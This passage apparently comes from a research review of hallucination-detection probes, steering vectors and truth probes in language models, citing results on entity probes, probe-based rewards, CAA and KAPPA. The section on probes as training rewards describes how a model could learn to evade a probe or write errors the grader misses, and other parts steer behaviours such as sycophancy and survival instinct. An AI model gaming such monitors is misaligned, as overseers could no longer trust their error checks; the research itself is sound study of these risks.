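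Taking the maximum score works well when errors are rare, but the maximum tends to rise with the number of claims. Among 20 true claims, the highest score averages 0.93, almost as high as the score of a typical false claim. Among 100 true claims, it averages 1.25. A fixed threshold would therefore flag long correct answers more often than short ones.

Coarse labels also introduce errors into the training data. If all 20 claims in the example get their answer's label of "wrong", the probe is trained to classify 18 true claims as false.

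### Letting the probe choose its tokens

An attention probe learns how to pool. It has one vector, q, that decides how much each token counts and another, v, that produces a score from each token's hidden state. In the version that EleutherAI tested, a number m also lets the weight depend on the token's position t:

aₜ = exp(q·hₜ + m·t) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ + m·s)

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ)

The sum in the first formula runs over all tokens, so the weights add up to 1. If q and m are zero, all tokens get equal weight and the probe computes a mean. A very large m puts all the weight on the last token. If q is very long and points in the same direction as v, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the weight, so the result is close to a maximum. A probe can also have several heads, each with its own q, v and m, and add up their scores.

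This flexibility doesn't always help. EleutherAI's attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging on one collection of text-classification datasets. On a second collection, where last-token probes do well, they had no clear advantage over last-token probes, even though a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe. Training has to find the right weights from a limited number of examples, and it doesn't always succeed. EleutherAI also ran these tests on classifying existing text, not on judging whether a model's answers were correct.

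Even perfect pooling produces one score per answer. A reader who wants to know which date to check needs a score for the date.

### From a web search to a label on every token

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train probes to find entities that a model has made up or used wrongly. Entities here include names, dates, places, quantities and citations. They are convenient because they have clear boundaries in the text, while a claim may spread over a whole sentence. The method has six steps:

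1. A model answers thousands of factual prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people, in up to 2,048 tokens. For most of them the prompt asks for as much specific detail as possible, which produces many entities and many errors.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, copies out each entity and looks for evidence. It labels the entity as supported, not supported, or impossible to verify. The last two both count as fabricated.
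3. The researchers match each entity to the exact words of the answer and discard any they cannot find there.
4. Every token takes the label of the entity it belongs to. Tokens outside any entity count as not fabricated.
5. A linear probe learns to predict these labels from each token's hidden state, about 95% of the way through the model's layers.
6. While the model writes a new answer, the probe scores each token as it appears. The score of an entity is the highest score among its tokens.

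Step 5 needs an unusual training objective because a wrong entity can contain correct tokens. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. Suppose the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 of being fabricated. These scores are sensible, but the usual loss, which adds up −ln(p) over the tokens, penalizes them heavily, at 6.3. A loss based only on the highest score is −ln(0.9), or 0.1. For a supported entity, this second loss is small only if every token scores low.

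Obeso and colleagues combine the two:

loss = (1 − ω) · (token loss) + ω · (highest-score loss)

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token loss provides plenty of training signal at the start, and the second term later allows the probe to rely on the tokens that reveal the error. Tokens inside entities get ten times the weight of other tokens, which are more numerous and would otherwise dominate the loss.

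### How well the probes find fabricated entities

The researchers mainly compare the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty, including the entropy of its next-token probabilities and semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, they cut the text just before an entity, have the model continue it ten times, and group the continuations by meaning. Many different meanings indicate that the model is unsure what to say.

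The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact consists of long factual answers, HealthBench of long medical answers, and MATH of worked solutions to mathematics problems. The probes were not trained on any data from HealthBench or MATH.

| Test set | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
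| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The adapters, like the add-on matrices that Kapoor and colleagues trained, change the language model itself. They lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%, but a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities removed this side effect and left the AUROC at 0.89.

The linear probe's advantage over uncertainty measures is clearest on long text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.85 on LongFact, compared with 0.76 for the best uncertainty measure. On TriviaQA, plain entropy scored slightly higher than the probe (0.94 against 0.92).

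Asking the model to check itself also works worse on long text. Obeso and colleagues showed each model a sentence from the model's own answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination (false or unsupported content). The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers and 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. Training the models for this task barely helped, so the probe's lead is less likely to come only from a poor choice of baseline, although a different prompt or a model that reasons before answering might do better.

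The linear probe still makes many mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, it catches 65% of the fabricated ones. In an answer with 18 supported and two fabricated entities, it would catch 1.3 fabrications and raise 1.8 false alarms on average.

Using the probe's score to decide whether the model could answer prevented most errors but also blocked more than half of the correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, Llama 3.3 70B normally gave about 21 correct and 55 wrong answers per 100 questions. Stopping it whenever a token scored above 0.5 reduced these to about 10 correct and 9 wrong.

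Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of 50 entities. In a further test on rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of 904 deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

A deeper limitation is that many false statements contain only real entities. One example in the labelled data is the claim that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. Both the Senate and Jackson are real, so any error is in the claimed relation between them. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, but these were a minority in the training data, where the typical entity was five tokens long.

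### Why long training text covers short answers better than the reverse

Srey and colleagues only tested how probes trained on short answers transfer to long text. Obeso and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on Llama 3.1 8B, using linear probes and the same training procedure for each. They took short answers from TriviaQA and long ones from LongFact.

Probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short answers. On long text, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long text. They improved with more short examples, but the gap remained at every training-set size.

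Long text contains many of the same cases as short answers, such as a name or a year that the model can or can't recall. It also contains entities in the middle of sentences, after hundreds of earlier tokens, and in lists and references. Trivia training data has one labelled answer per question and none of this variety. Obeso and colleagues likewise attribute the asymmetry to differences in the data, not the probe's capacity.

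The small loss on short answers was measured on an easy test, so it may exaggerate how well the probes transfer. The TriviaQA set includes only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. This removes the uncertain cases, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the model knows the subject at all. Servedio and colleagues kept only uncertain cases and found that probes performed close to chance.

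The other feature is that Claude labelled both the long training text and the long test text. A probe trained on the long text can learn Claude's labelling habits, such as a bias against obscure details, and score higher on the long test set for reproducing them. A probe trained on trivia has less opportunity to learn these habits. Human labels for the long test set would show how much of the 0.10 this explains.

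The short answers here are also free text. The experiment uses no probe trained on lettered options, which would have to transfer across a change in format as well as length.

### Near-chance results on summaries and biomedical answers

The strongest evidence against these probes comes from an appendix to *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. It applies the probes that Obeso and colleagues released for Llama 3.1 8B, including the adapters, to the six ProbeDrift datasets. The scores are prediction-rejection ratios, for which guessing gives 0:

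| Dataset | Released entity probe | SAPLMA probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| CoQA | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | −0.05 | 0.39 |

On all three long-form datasets, the entity probe does no better than guessing. It was trained on about 10,000 examples, compared with 1,800 for each SAPLMA probe, so a lack of data cannot explain the result.

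The results on the two summary datasets are probably explained by a different kind of error. A summary is wrong if it disagrees with the article, even if what it says is true. A probe trained to detect unfamiliar entities might flag an accurate summary that names a person the model has never encountered, and miss an inaccurate one that attaches a familiar name to the wrong action. Obeso and colleagues state that their method does not target text that contradicts a source.

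The scoring also changed. ProbeDrift gives each answer one label, so the test treated a whole summary as a single entity, with labels as coarse as those in the 20-claim example. The labels come from AlignScore, which agreed only weakly with human judgement on XSum.

The poor result on PubMedQA is harder to explain, because its questions are about the world and the HealthBench results show that the probes can handle medical text. AlignScore's labels may be partly responsible here too, and the bare yes-or-no answers contain no entity for the probe to assess. The appendix doesn't repeat the test with the judge's labels, which changed SAPLMA's results considerably.

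The result on TriviaQA does suggest some brittleness. The released probe was trained partly on TriviaQA questions, the errors are of the kind it was built to detect, and an answer of two or three words is nearly the same thing as an entity. In the tests by Obeso and colleagues, the probe with adapters had an AUROC of 0.97 on TriviaQA, or 0.93 on a scale where guessing scores 0. ProbeDrift measured 0.37 on a roughly comparable scale, well below the 0.69 that the model's own sequence probability achieves without any training. The earlier test left out questions with mixed results, but a probe that loses this much on a familiar dataset must still depend on details of how the researchers select questions, word prompts or score answers.

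The near-zero scores on summaries are therefore little evidence of how well the probe detects fabricated facts in a biography, but they do rule out using an entity probe as a general detector of bad long answers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by labeling the entities in PubMedQA answers through web search and testing the same probe on each one.

### Rewriting each claim before probing it

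*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) applies a probe to each claim separately. A model writes a text of up to 512 tokens, and GPT-4o mini splits it into atomic claims and rewrites each one as a complete sentence. For example, it replaces "He" in "He is a fellow of the American Academy" with the person's name. A language model then processes each sentence without the surrounding text, and the probe reads the hidden state at the sentence's last token.

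The probe here classifies a short statement in a standard form, much as truth probes always have, and does not use the hidden states from which the model wrote the original text. The rewriting step removes most of the change in format and length that makes other probes fail. But the system has to wait until a claim is complete and run a second model, and it loses any information that the original context contained.

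Han and colleagues trained probes on texts about a range of objects and topics and tested them on biographies. The probes' AUROC rose with model size, from 0.73 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 405B. They did better than semantic entropy and about as well as methods that compare many sampled texts, which need up to a hundred times as much computation. On claims written by GPT-4o mini, whose hidden states are not public, the probes' AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.71.

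These figures are lower than those of Obeso and colleagues, but they don't show that claims are a worse unit than entities. Han and colleagues used far less training data, trained and tested on different subjects, and took their labels from a different source.

Both studies suggest that the probes rely more on the text itself than on information found only in the model that wrote it. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.77 on claims written by the 405B model, about the same as a probe on the 405B model itself. When Obeso and colleagues applied probes to text written by other models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text from the probe's own model.

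Later work has tried more complex probes on individual tokens. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen 2.5 7B and reported an AUROC of 0.95 on LongFact, against 0.90 for a linear probe. These AUROC values may be unreliable because they match the reported accuracies to four decimal places. The share of fabrications caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 0.69 to 0.70, which suggests a much smaller improvement.

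### What the labels cost

Long text has no answer key, so labeling it requires checking every detail. Obeso and colleagues paid about $0.70 to label each text of one to two thousand tokens. Their main probes used 22,000 long texts from five models, which would cost roughly $15,400 to label at that rate. Han and colleagues measured a cost of $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two-thirds of it for search queries.

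Researchers can reduce the cost of labelling considerably. For three of the models, Obeso and colleagues labelled only 2,000 texts each, at about $1,400 per model, and the linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact. Researchers can also reuse labelled texts from one model to train a probe for another. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did almost equally well when its training texts came from Llama 3.1 8B, with differences of at most 0.02. Detecting a new kind of error would still require new labels.

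### Using a probe as a training reward

A trained probe takes far fewer resources to run than a web search. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses probes in reinforcement learning to train a model to make fewer factual errors. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Probes grade each output in place of the fact-checking system that would normally be needed.

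The model is Gemma 3 12B, and all the probes are attention probes trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends. A second estimates how likely the claim is to be false. If that estimate is high enough, a separate prompt has the model maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the response, one for retractions and the other for corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.

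After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, as graded by Gemini. This total has three parts:

- 10 percentage points come from the model making fewer errors in its first attempt.
- 35 points come from inserting the corrections into the text as the model writes, which makes the rest of the text more accurate.
- 13 points come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

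Most of the improvement thus depends on running the probes alongside the model, and only a small part remains when the model writes without them. The average answer still contained about 63 claims, so the model did not achieve that part by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with the $344,000 that Prasad and colleagues estimate for Gemini with web search.

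Training a model against a probe can teach it to raise the probe's score without becoming more accurate, because the score is an imperfect measure of accuracy. The model could learn to change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects errors, or to write false text that the probe happens to score highly. This risk doesn't arise when the probe is used only for monitoring.

Prasad and colleagues prevent the first possibility by having a frozen copy of the original model process the text that the trained model writes, and applying the probe to the frozen copy's hidden states. The reward therefore depends only on the words, so the trained model can't increase it by changing its own hidden states unless the words change too. The second possibility remains, although the ratings for readability and relevance rule out some of the stranger ways of exploiting it.

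The evidence so far is reassuring within a limited range. The share of errors that Gemini judged the model to have corrected was still rising at the end of training. Selecting the response with the best probe score also gave better results as the number of attempts increased, up to 256. If the probe had easily exploited flaws, this selection would eventually favour bad responses. The reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's own hidden states, so training had not made those states unreadable.

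But Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the outcome, so if the model had learned to write errors that Gemini misses, those errors would have counted as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, and they acknowledge that longer training might make it easier for a model to evade the probe than to become more accurate. A probe score that keeps rising after an independent fact-checker's grades level off would be a warning sign of this.

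## Steering free text with directions found in multiple-choice prompts

A direction that separates two groups of hidden states can also be used as a steering vector. One popular steering method gets its directions from questions with two lettered options. As with multiple-choice probes, a direction found at a single answer letter may not work when the model writes a paragraph. Few experiments test this directly, because most recent work on free text learns its directions from written answers.

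### Contrastive activation addition

Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, or CAA, in 2024. It uses questions in which one option shows a behaviour and the other does not. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offers a quiz now that pays $1 for a right answer or a quiz next week that pays $2. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, follow the same procedure:

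1. Write the question with its options under "(A)" and "(B)", and make two copies. One copy ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the other letter.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the hidden state at the letter in one layer. Call the two states h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Average the differences over all N questions: v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).
4. When the model answers a new prompt, replace the hidden state h in that layer with h' = h + λv.

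λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour. The experimenter adds the vector once on a lettered question, just before the answer, but usually at every new token in free text. The experimenter supplies both letters in step 1, so v compares two possible answers regardless of which one the model would have given.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that v is the constant shift that minimizes the average squared distance between h⁻ᵢ + v and h⁺ᵢ. But this criterion covers only the hidden states at the answer letter, not the text the model writes after the shift.

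Im and Li also compared v, the mean difference, with the weights of a linear classifier, which is the direction a probe would learn. They learned both vectors from answer letters and tested them on lettered questions about seven behaviours, using a 7B Llama chat model. The model chose the target option 75% of the time on average when steered with v and 57% when steered with the classifier's weights. The classifier's vector may have done worse partly because it was too short, since the largest multiplier they tried was 3. For free text, they learned their vectors from written answers, so that part of their evaluation does not test transfer from letters.

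### What randomising the letters removes

The two copies of each question differ in their final letter as well as in the behaviour. To see how this affects v, suppose that the hidden state at the letter is a simple sum:

h = m + s·a + t·b

Here m is the part that both copies share. The number s is 1 for the letter A and −1 for B, while t is 1 if the letter stands for the behaviour and −1 if it does not. If the behaviour is under A in a share p of the questions, the average difference is

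v = 2b + 2(2p − 1)a

If the behaviour is always under A, then p = 1 and v = 2a + 2b. Adding this vector could make the model more likely to answer A regardless of the options' content. The term with a disappears if the behaviour is equally often under A and B, so researchers randomise which letter is assigned to the behaviour.

Randomising leaves b unchanged, and b can contain more than the behaviour. The hidden state may also reflect how the model connects a letter to its option, or whether the model was about to write that letter. A model that normally picks the quiz next week will assign low probability to most of the positive letters and high probability to most of the negative ones. The vector would then partly encode the difference between an unlikely and a likely choice from a list, which has no clear counterpart in a paragraph.

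Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *AutoLexSteer* that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, wording and answer format, and that a vector can pick up any of these differences. They use clues to a word instead of answer options. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", for example, they contrast the clues "money, finance, teller, account" with "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The vector is the average difference between hidden states at the last token of such prompts, so it isn't computed from answer letters or written answers.

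Wang and colleagues tested these vectors on unfinished sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model rated the change in meaning on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.66 on sentences that would normally lead to the original word and 0.18 on unrelated sentences, so the vectors mostly affected the intended contexts. They also steered some behaviours, such as sycophancy, in a smaller set of experiments. But the main test required changing only one idea at the end of a sentence, which is much easier than keeping up a behaviour through a long answer.

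### Uneven effects on lettered questions

CAA can be unreliable even when both the training and the test use letters. Tan and colleagues tested it on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured the model's preference as

preference = score of the positive letter − score of the negative letter

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. They computed this preference at seven strengths, with λ from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. If the preference starts at −2 and the slope is 1.5, adding the vector with λ = 1 raises the preference to −0.5. The positive letter's share of the probability given to the two letters rises from 12% to 38%, but greedy decoding still picks the other letter.

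The slopes varied widely from question to question. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The average slope can still be well above zero in such cases. For example, if the slope is 2 on 60% of the questions and −1 on the rest, the average is 0.8.

The answer letters also still mattered after randomisation. In a dataset about accepting correction, the vector worked better when option B described the behaviour, while in one about a model's awareness of being a language model, it worked better when option A did. Questions with "Yes" and "No" options showed a similar bias. Randomising had balanced the vector, but the later layers could still turn the same shift into a change of letter more easily in one direction than the other. Correcting the model's initial preference for A or B would not help, because the bias is in how much the preference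 changes.

Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors transfer to other prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked with the original prompt usually still worked, but their average effect was smaller, especially for Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people often want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

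Results on newer models are also uneven. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested letter vectors on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 2 9B. Steering at the best layer raised the share of short-sighted answers from 24% to 98%, but raised the share of sycophantic answers only from 54% to 78%.

### Vectors learned from written answers

According to Hundia and colleagues, Rimsky and colleagues applied their letter vectors to open-ended questions and found limited transfer. Hundia and colleagues did not repeat that test. For free text, they learned a second set of vectors from the model's own written answers. The model answered each prompt twice, once with system-prompt instructions to show the behaviour and once with instructions to show its opposite.

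They took the hidden states from three places. One set of vectors used an average over all the tokens of the answer, and another used only the last token. A third used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with the system prompt still in place. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B without steering and with steering at the best layer:

| Behaviour | Letter vector, lettered questions | Average over answer, free text | End of prompt, free text | Last token of answer, free text |
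|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.98 | 0.39 → 0.65 |
| Accepting correction | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.72 → 1.00 | 0.76 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.95 |
| Hallucination | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.26 → 0.98 | 0.28 → 0.97 | 0.25 → 0.39 |
| Survival instinct | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.23 → 0.76 | 0.21 → 0.99 | 0.25 → 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.89 | 0.43 → 0.87 | 0.40 → 0.69 |

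The lettered scores are shares of 50 answers. The others are a language model's ratings of 32 texts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the two are not directly comparable. Strong steering often produced nonsense, which the rating model could mislabel as hallucination, so Hundia and colleagues rejected any setting that did not give fluent text for at least 29 of the 32 prompts.

Free text can therefore be steered if the vector comes from suitable data. The vectors from the end of the prompt each come from a single token position, as letter vectors do, yet they worked about as well as averages over whole answers. They differ from letter vectors in that they contrast two instructions about how to behave instead of two letters. This suggests that letter vectors transfer poorly mainly because of what they contrast, and less because they come from a single token. Confirming this would require testing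 both kinds of vector on the same free-text prompts.

Hundia and colleagues also asked whether an easily readable direction is a good one for steering. They project each training example onto the line through the two group averages and compute

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical standard deviation within a group)

A high d′ means examples with and without the behaviour are far apart. For each behaviour, the researchers picked the three layers with the highest d′ and kept the one that steered best on validation data. In the median case, this achieved 97% of the best possible gain on lettered questions. On free text, the figure was 100% for vectors averaged over the answer, 99% for those from the end of the prompt and 90% for those from the last token. Layers where a direction separates the groups well therefore tend to be good for steering.

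The same direction was much less useful for detecting the behaviour in individual answers than for steering free text. After steering, the researchers fed each finished answer back into the unsteered model and used its position along that direction to predict whether it showed the behaviour. They compared these predictions with the true labels using a correlation that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. On lettered questions, the correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 for three behaviours, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. On free text, the results varied too much across behaviours, models and types of vector for the method to be dependable.

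Steering vectors learned from written answers can also fail when the writing task changes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, learned vectors for 36 style features, such as a formal tone or rhyme. They averaged hidden states over all the tokens of answers to general questions on topics such as exercise and public speaking. They then used the vectors to steer Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in writing summaries and emails.

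Many features weakened in the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Section headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because one language model rated the original answers from 0 to 100 and another rated the summaries and emails on a five-point scale.

Even on the original questions, rhyme and screenplay format were hard to produce, though bullet points and a formal tone worked well in both models. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that features of the whole text are easier to steer than features that matter only in certain places. This explanation fits the formula h' = h + λv, which adds the same vector at every token and so gives the model no information about where a line should end. Combining up to four vectors weakened the features and made the text less coherent.

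A letter vector would face this change of task as well as the change from a letter to written text.

### Correcting the choice of option with KAPPA

KAPPA, the intervention in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, applies directions found in multiple-choice prompts to free-text generation. Park, Pyun and Jo designed it for cases where a probe identifies the correct option but the model picks a wrong one.

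They train two linear probes on the hidden state just before the model names its option. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. The difference between the knowledge probe's accuracy and the model's own shows how large the gap is:

| Dataset | Qwen 2.5 7B: model | Qwen 2.5 7B: probe | Llama 3.1 8B: model | Llama 3.1 8B: probe |
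|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, here with four answer options and no written reasoning. The gap is large on tests of truthfulness and bias but almost absent on school science.

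For a question with k options, each probe produces k scores, which form the vectors z_know and z_pred. KAPPA finds the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the prediction scores equal to α times the knowledge scores:

h' = h + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (α · z_know − z_pred)

The columns of W are the weights of the prediction probe. If there were only one score and W were a single direction of length 1, the formula would move h along that direction by α · z_know − z_pred. For example, a prediction score of 0.8, a knowledge score of −0.5 and α = 1 would give a shift of −1.3. KAPPA computes a new shift for each hidden state, whereas CAA adds the same vector to every input.

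Steering with these directions can work well on multiple-choice questions. Applying KAPPA in six layers raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, compared with 62.3% for CAA. The same version raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 58.8% to 64.1%.

In the free-form test described earlier, Park, Pyun and Jo applied KAPPA in one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The results for the same one-layer version on listed options are useful for comparison:

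| Dataset | Listed options: without → with KAPPA | Free-form answers: without → with KAPPA |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% → 60.6% | 41.7% → 44.2% |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% → 84.1% | 89.7% → 89.9% |
| GSM8K | 47.8% → 49.6% | 91.6% → 90.7% |

The changes are small both in free-form answers and on listed options, so the table doesn't show a large effect disappearing in free text. A free-form test with Llama would have been more informative, because one-layer KAPPA gained 11 points with that model on TruthfulQA with listed options.

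The gain of 2.5 points on TruthfulQA may also be noise. The multiple-choice test sets repeat each question with its options in several orders, and their sizes imply 276 different TruthfulQA questions. If the free-form test used the same questions, 2.5 points would be about seven extra correct answers. That net gain would be hard to explain by chance only if KAPPA corrected or spoiled no more than about ten answers in total. If the other free-form tests also reused the multiple-choice questions, the gain on BBQ-Age is about three answers and the loss on GSM8K about twelve.

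KAPPA's effect is also unclear when the prompt has no options. Each coordinate of z_know and z_pred stands for an option in a list, and free text has no first or second option. Park, Pyun and Jo argue that the coordinates represent more abstract features of the output. In support, they show that probes from TruthfulQA, where the labels were numbers, improved agreement between the model and the knowledge probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, where the labels were letters. KAPPA is therefore unlikely to work only by raising the score of a particular symbol, but the coordinates may still partly encode an option's position in the list.

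The knowledge probe may also have learned something simpler than the truth. A direction can score well on TruthfulQA by detecting cautious wording, as the comparison by Armstrong and colleagues suggested. For about half of the questions in BBQ, the right answer is that the text does not give enough information, and Llama chose this option far too rarely. A probe that favoured it would therefore appear to track knowledge. Making a model more cautious could be useful, but it is not the same as helping it express what it knows.

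The free-form results therefore show mainly that KAPPA does little harm. The one-layer version uses α = 30, which greatly exaggerates the knowledge scores, yet accuracy hardly changed. The intervention may preserve good answers, or the later layers may make little use of these directions when the model writes freely. Applying a random shift of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

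### Predicting an answer without producing it

Another way to test a direction is to remove it. Ghosh (2026) did this with linear truth probes on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. The prompt told each model to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The probes' readings on these falsehoods also moved towards "true".

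Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. It should have undone most of the effect if the persona changed the answers by changing the truth reading. A second probe, placed where the model gives its answer, correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences.

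A direction can predict an answer without producing it if both depend on the same cause. Let c be the strength of the persona, and suppose that it affects the hidden state along two perpendicular directions of length 1, u and r:

h = c·u + c·r

A probe along u reads u·h = c. Suppose that the model's tendency to accept the falsehood is

0.1(u·h) + 0.9(r·h) = c

The reading of a probe along u then correlates perfectly with this tendency, but u accounts for only 10% of the persona's effect. Most of the effect goes through r, so removing u from the hidden state lowers the tendency only to 0.9c.

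The example also shows why successful steering can mislead. Adding λu raises the tendency by 0.1λ, so a large enough λ can change the answer through a direction that normally contributes little. Steering tests whether the model responds to a direction, but testing whether the model relies on that direction requires removing it. Published experiments can use large strengths, and Hundia and colleagues tested λ up to 10.

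Removing directions can also give misleading results, because later layers may recover the missing information from other parts of the hidden state, or the model may represent truth along several directions or in a form that linear probes can't detect. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect occurs in all four families, but less certain about the mechanism. The small reductions show that the persona's effect mostly doesn't depend on the directions Ghosh removed, but it may still depend on some other representation of truth.

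How well a probe works also depends on which token it is applied to. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a standard truth probe on models playing characters with false beliefs. The probe scored 0.63, close to chance, on the last token of the statement and 0.90 on the token that ends the model's turn. Further changes, including training questions that forced the model to give the opposite answer, raised the score to 0.98.

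A persona may also change the direction itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness while models played different characters, and found that the vector for the same trait differed between personas. The larger differences were associated with differences in how well steering and probes worked. A vector learned from a model's default assistant persona may therefore be less effective when the prompt assigns another persona, even if the answer format stays the same.

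## Reading a planned text from the hidden state before it is written

If a language model plans its response, a probe might be able to read part of that plan from the hidden state before the model writes the first word. Several research groups have predicted features of a response this way, often accurately. But an accurate early prediction doesn't show that the model planned the later text, just as a direction in the hidden state can predict an answer without causing it.

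### Predicting a response from its prompt

The broadest claim of this kind comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They argue that the hidden state at the end of a prompt encodes properties of the entire response. To test this, they trained small neural probes to predict six such properties under greedy decoding:

| Property of the response | Prompts | Score from guessing |
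|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Chat requests | Correlation of 0 |
| Number of reasoning steps | Math problems | Correlation of 0 |
| Which of four animals appears | First sentences of stories | 25% |
| Which of five options the model picks after an explanation | Commonsense questions | 20% |
| Whether the chosen answer is correct | Medical and science questions | 50% |
| Whether the model takes the right side on a claim | Factual statements | 50% |

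The experiments covered four families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The probes did better than guessing on all six properties. For length and number of steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the chat versions and more weakly in the base versions. The probes also did better than guessing on a second dataset for each task, for example when they moved from grade-school math problems to harder ones. Probing a model predicted the length of its answer much better than asking the model to estimate it.

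Some of these responses are short. The story task asks for a single sentence that introduces an animal, and the multiple-choice task asks for one short sentence of explanation before the answer. The multiple-choice prompt also lists the options, and a model can select one as soon as it has processed the list, so the probe may be reading that selection rather than a plan for the explanation. The probes' data also included hidden states from partly written responses, cut off several tokens before the animal or option appeared.

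Dong and colleagues then applied the probes at evenly spaced points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first forms an outline, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the overall goal. But hidden states in the middle of a response differ from those at the end of a prompt, so accuracy may have dipped partly because the probes fit them badly.

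Guessing is also a weak baseline for these tasks. A request for an essay leads to a longer response than a request for a capital city, and a hard math problem takes more steps than an easy one. A classifier trained only on the words of the prompt could learn both patterns. Dong and colleagues don't compare their probes with such a classifier, and they leave open whether the information they decode influences the response.

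### Predicting whether the answer will be right

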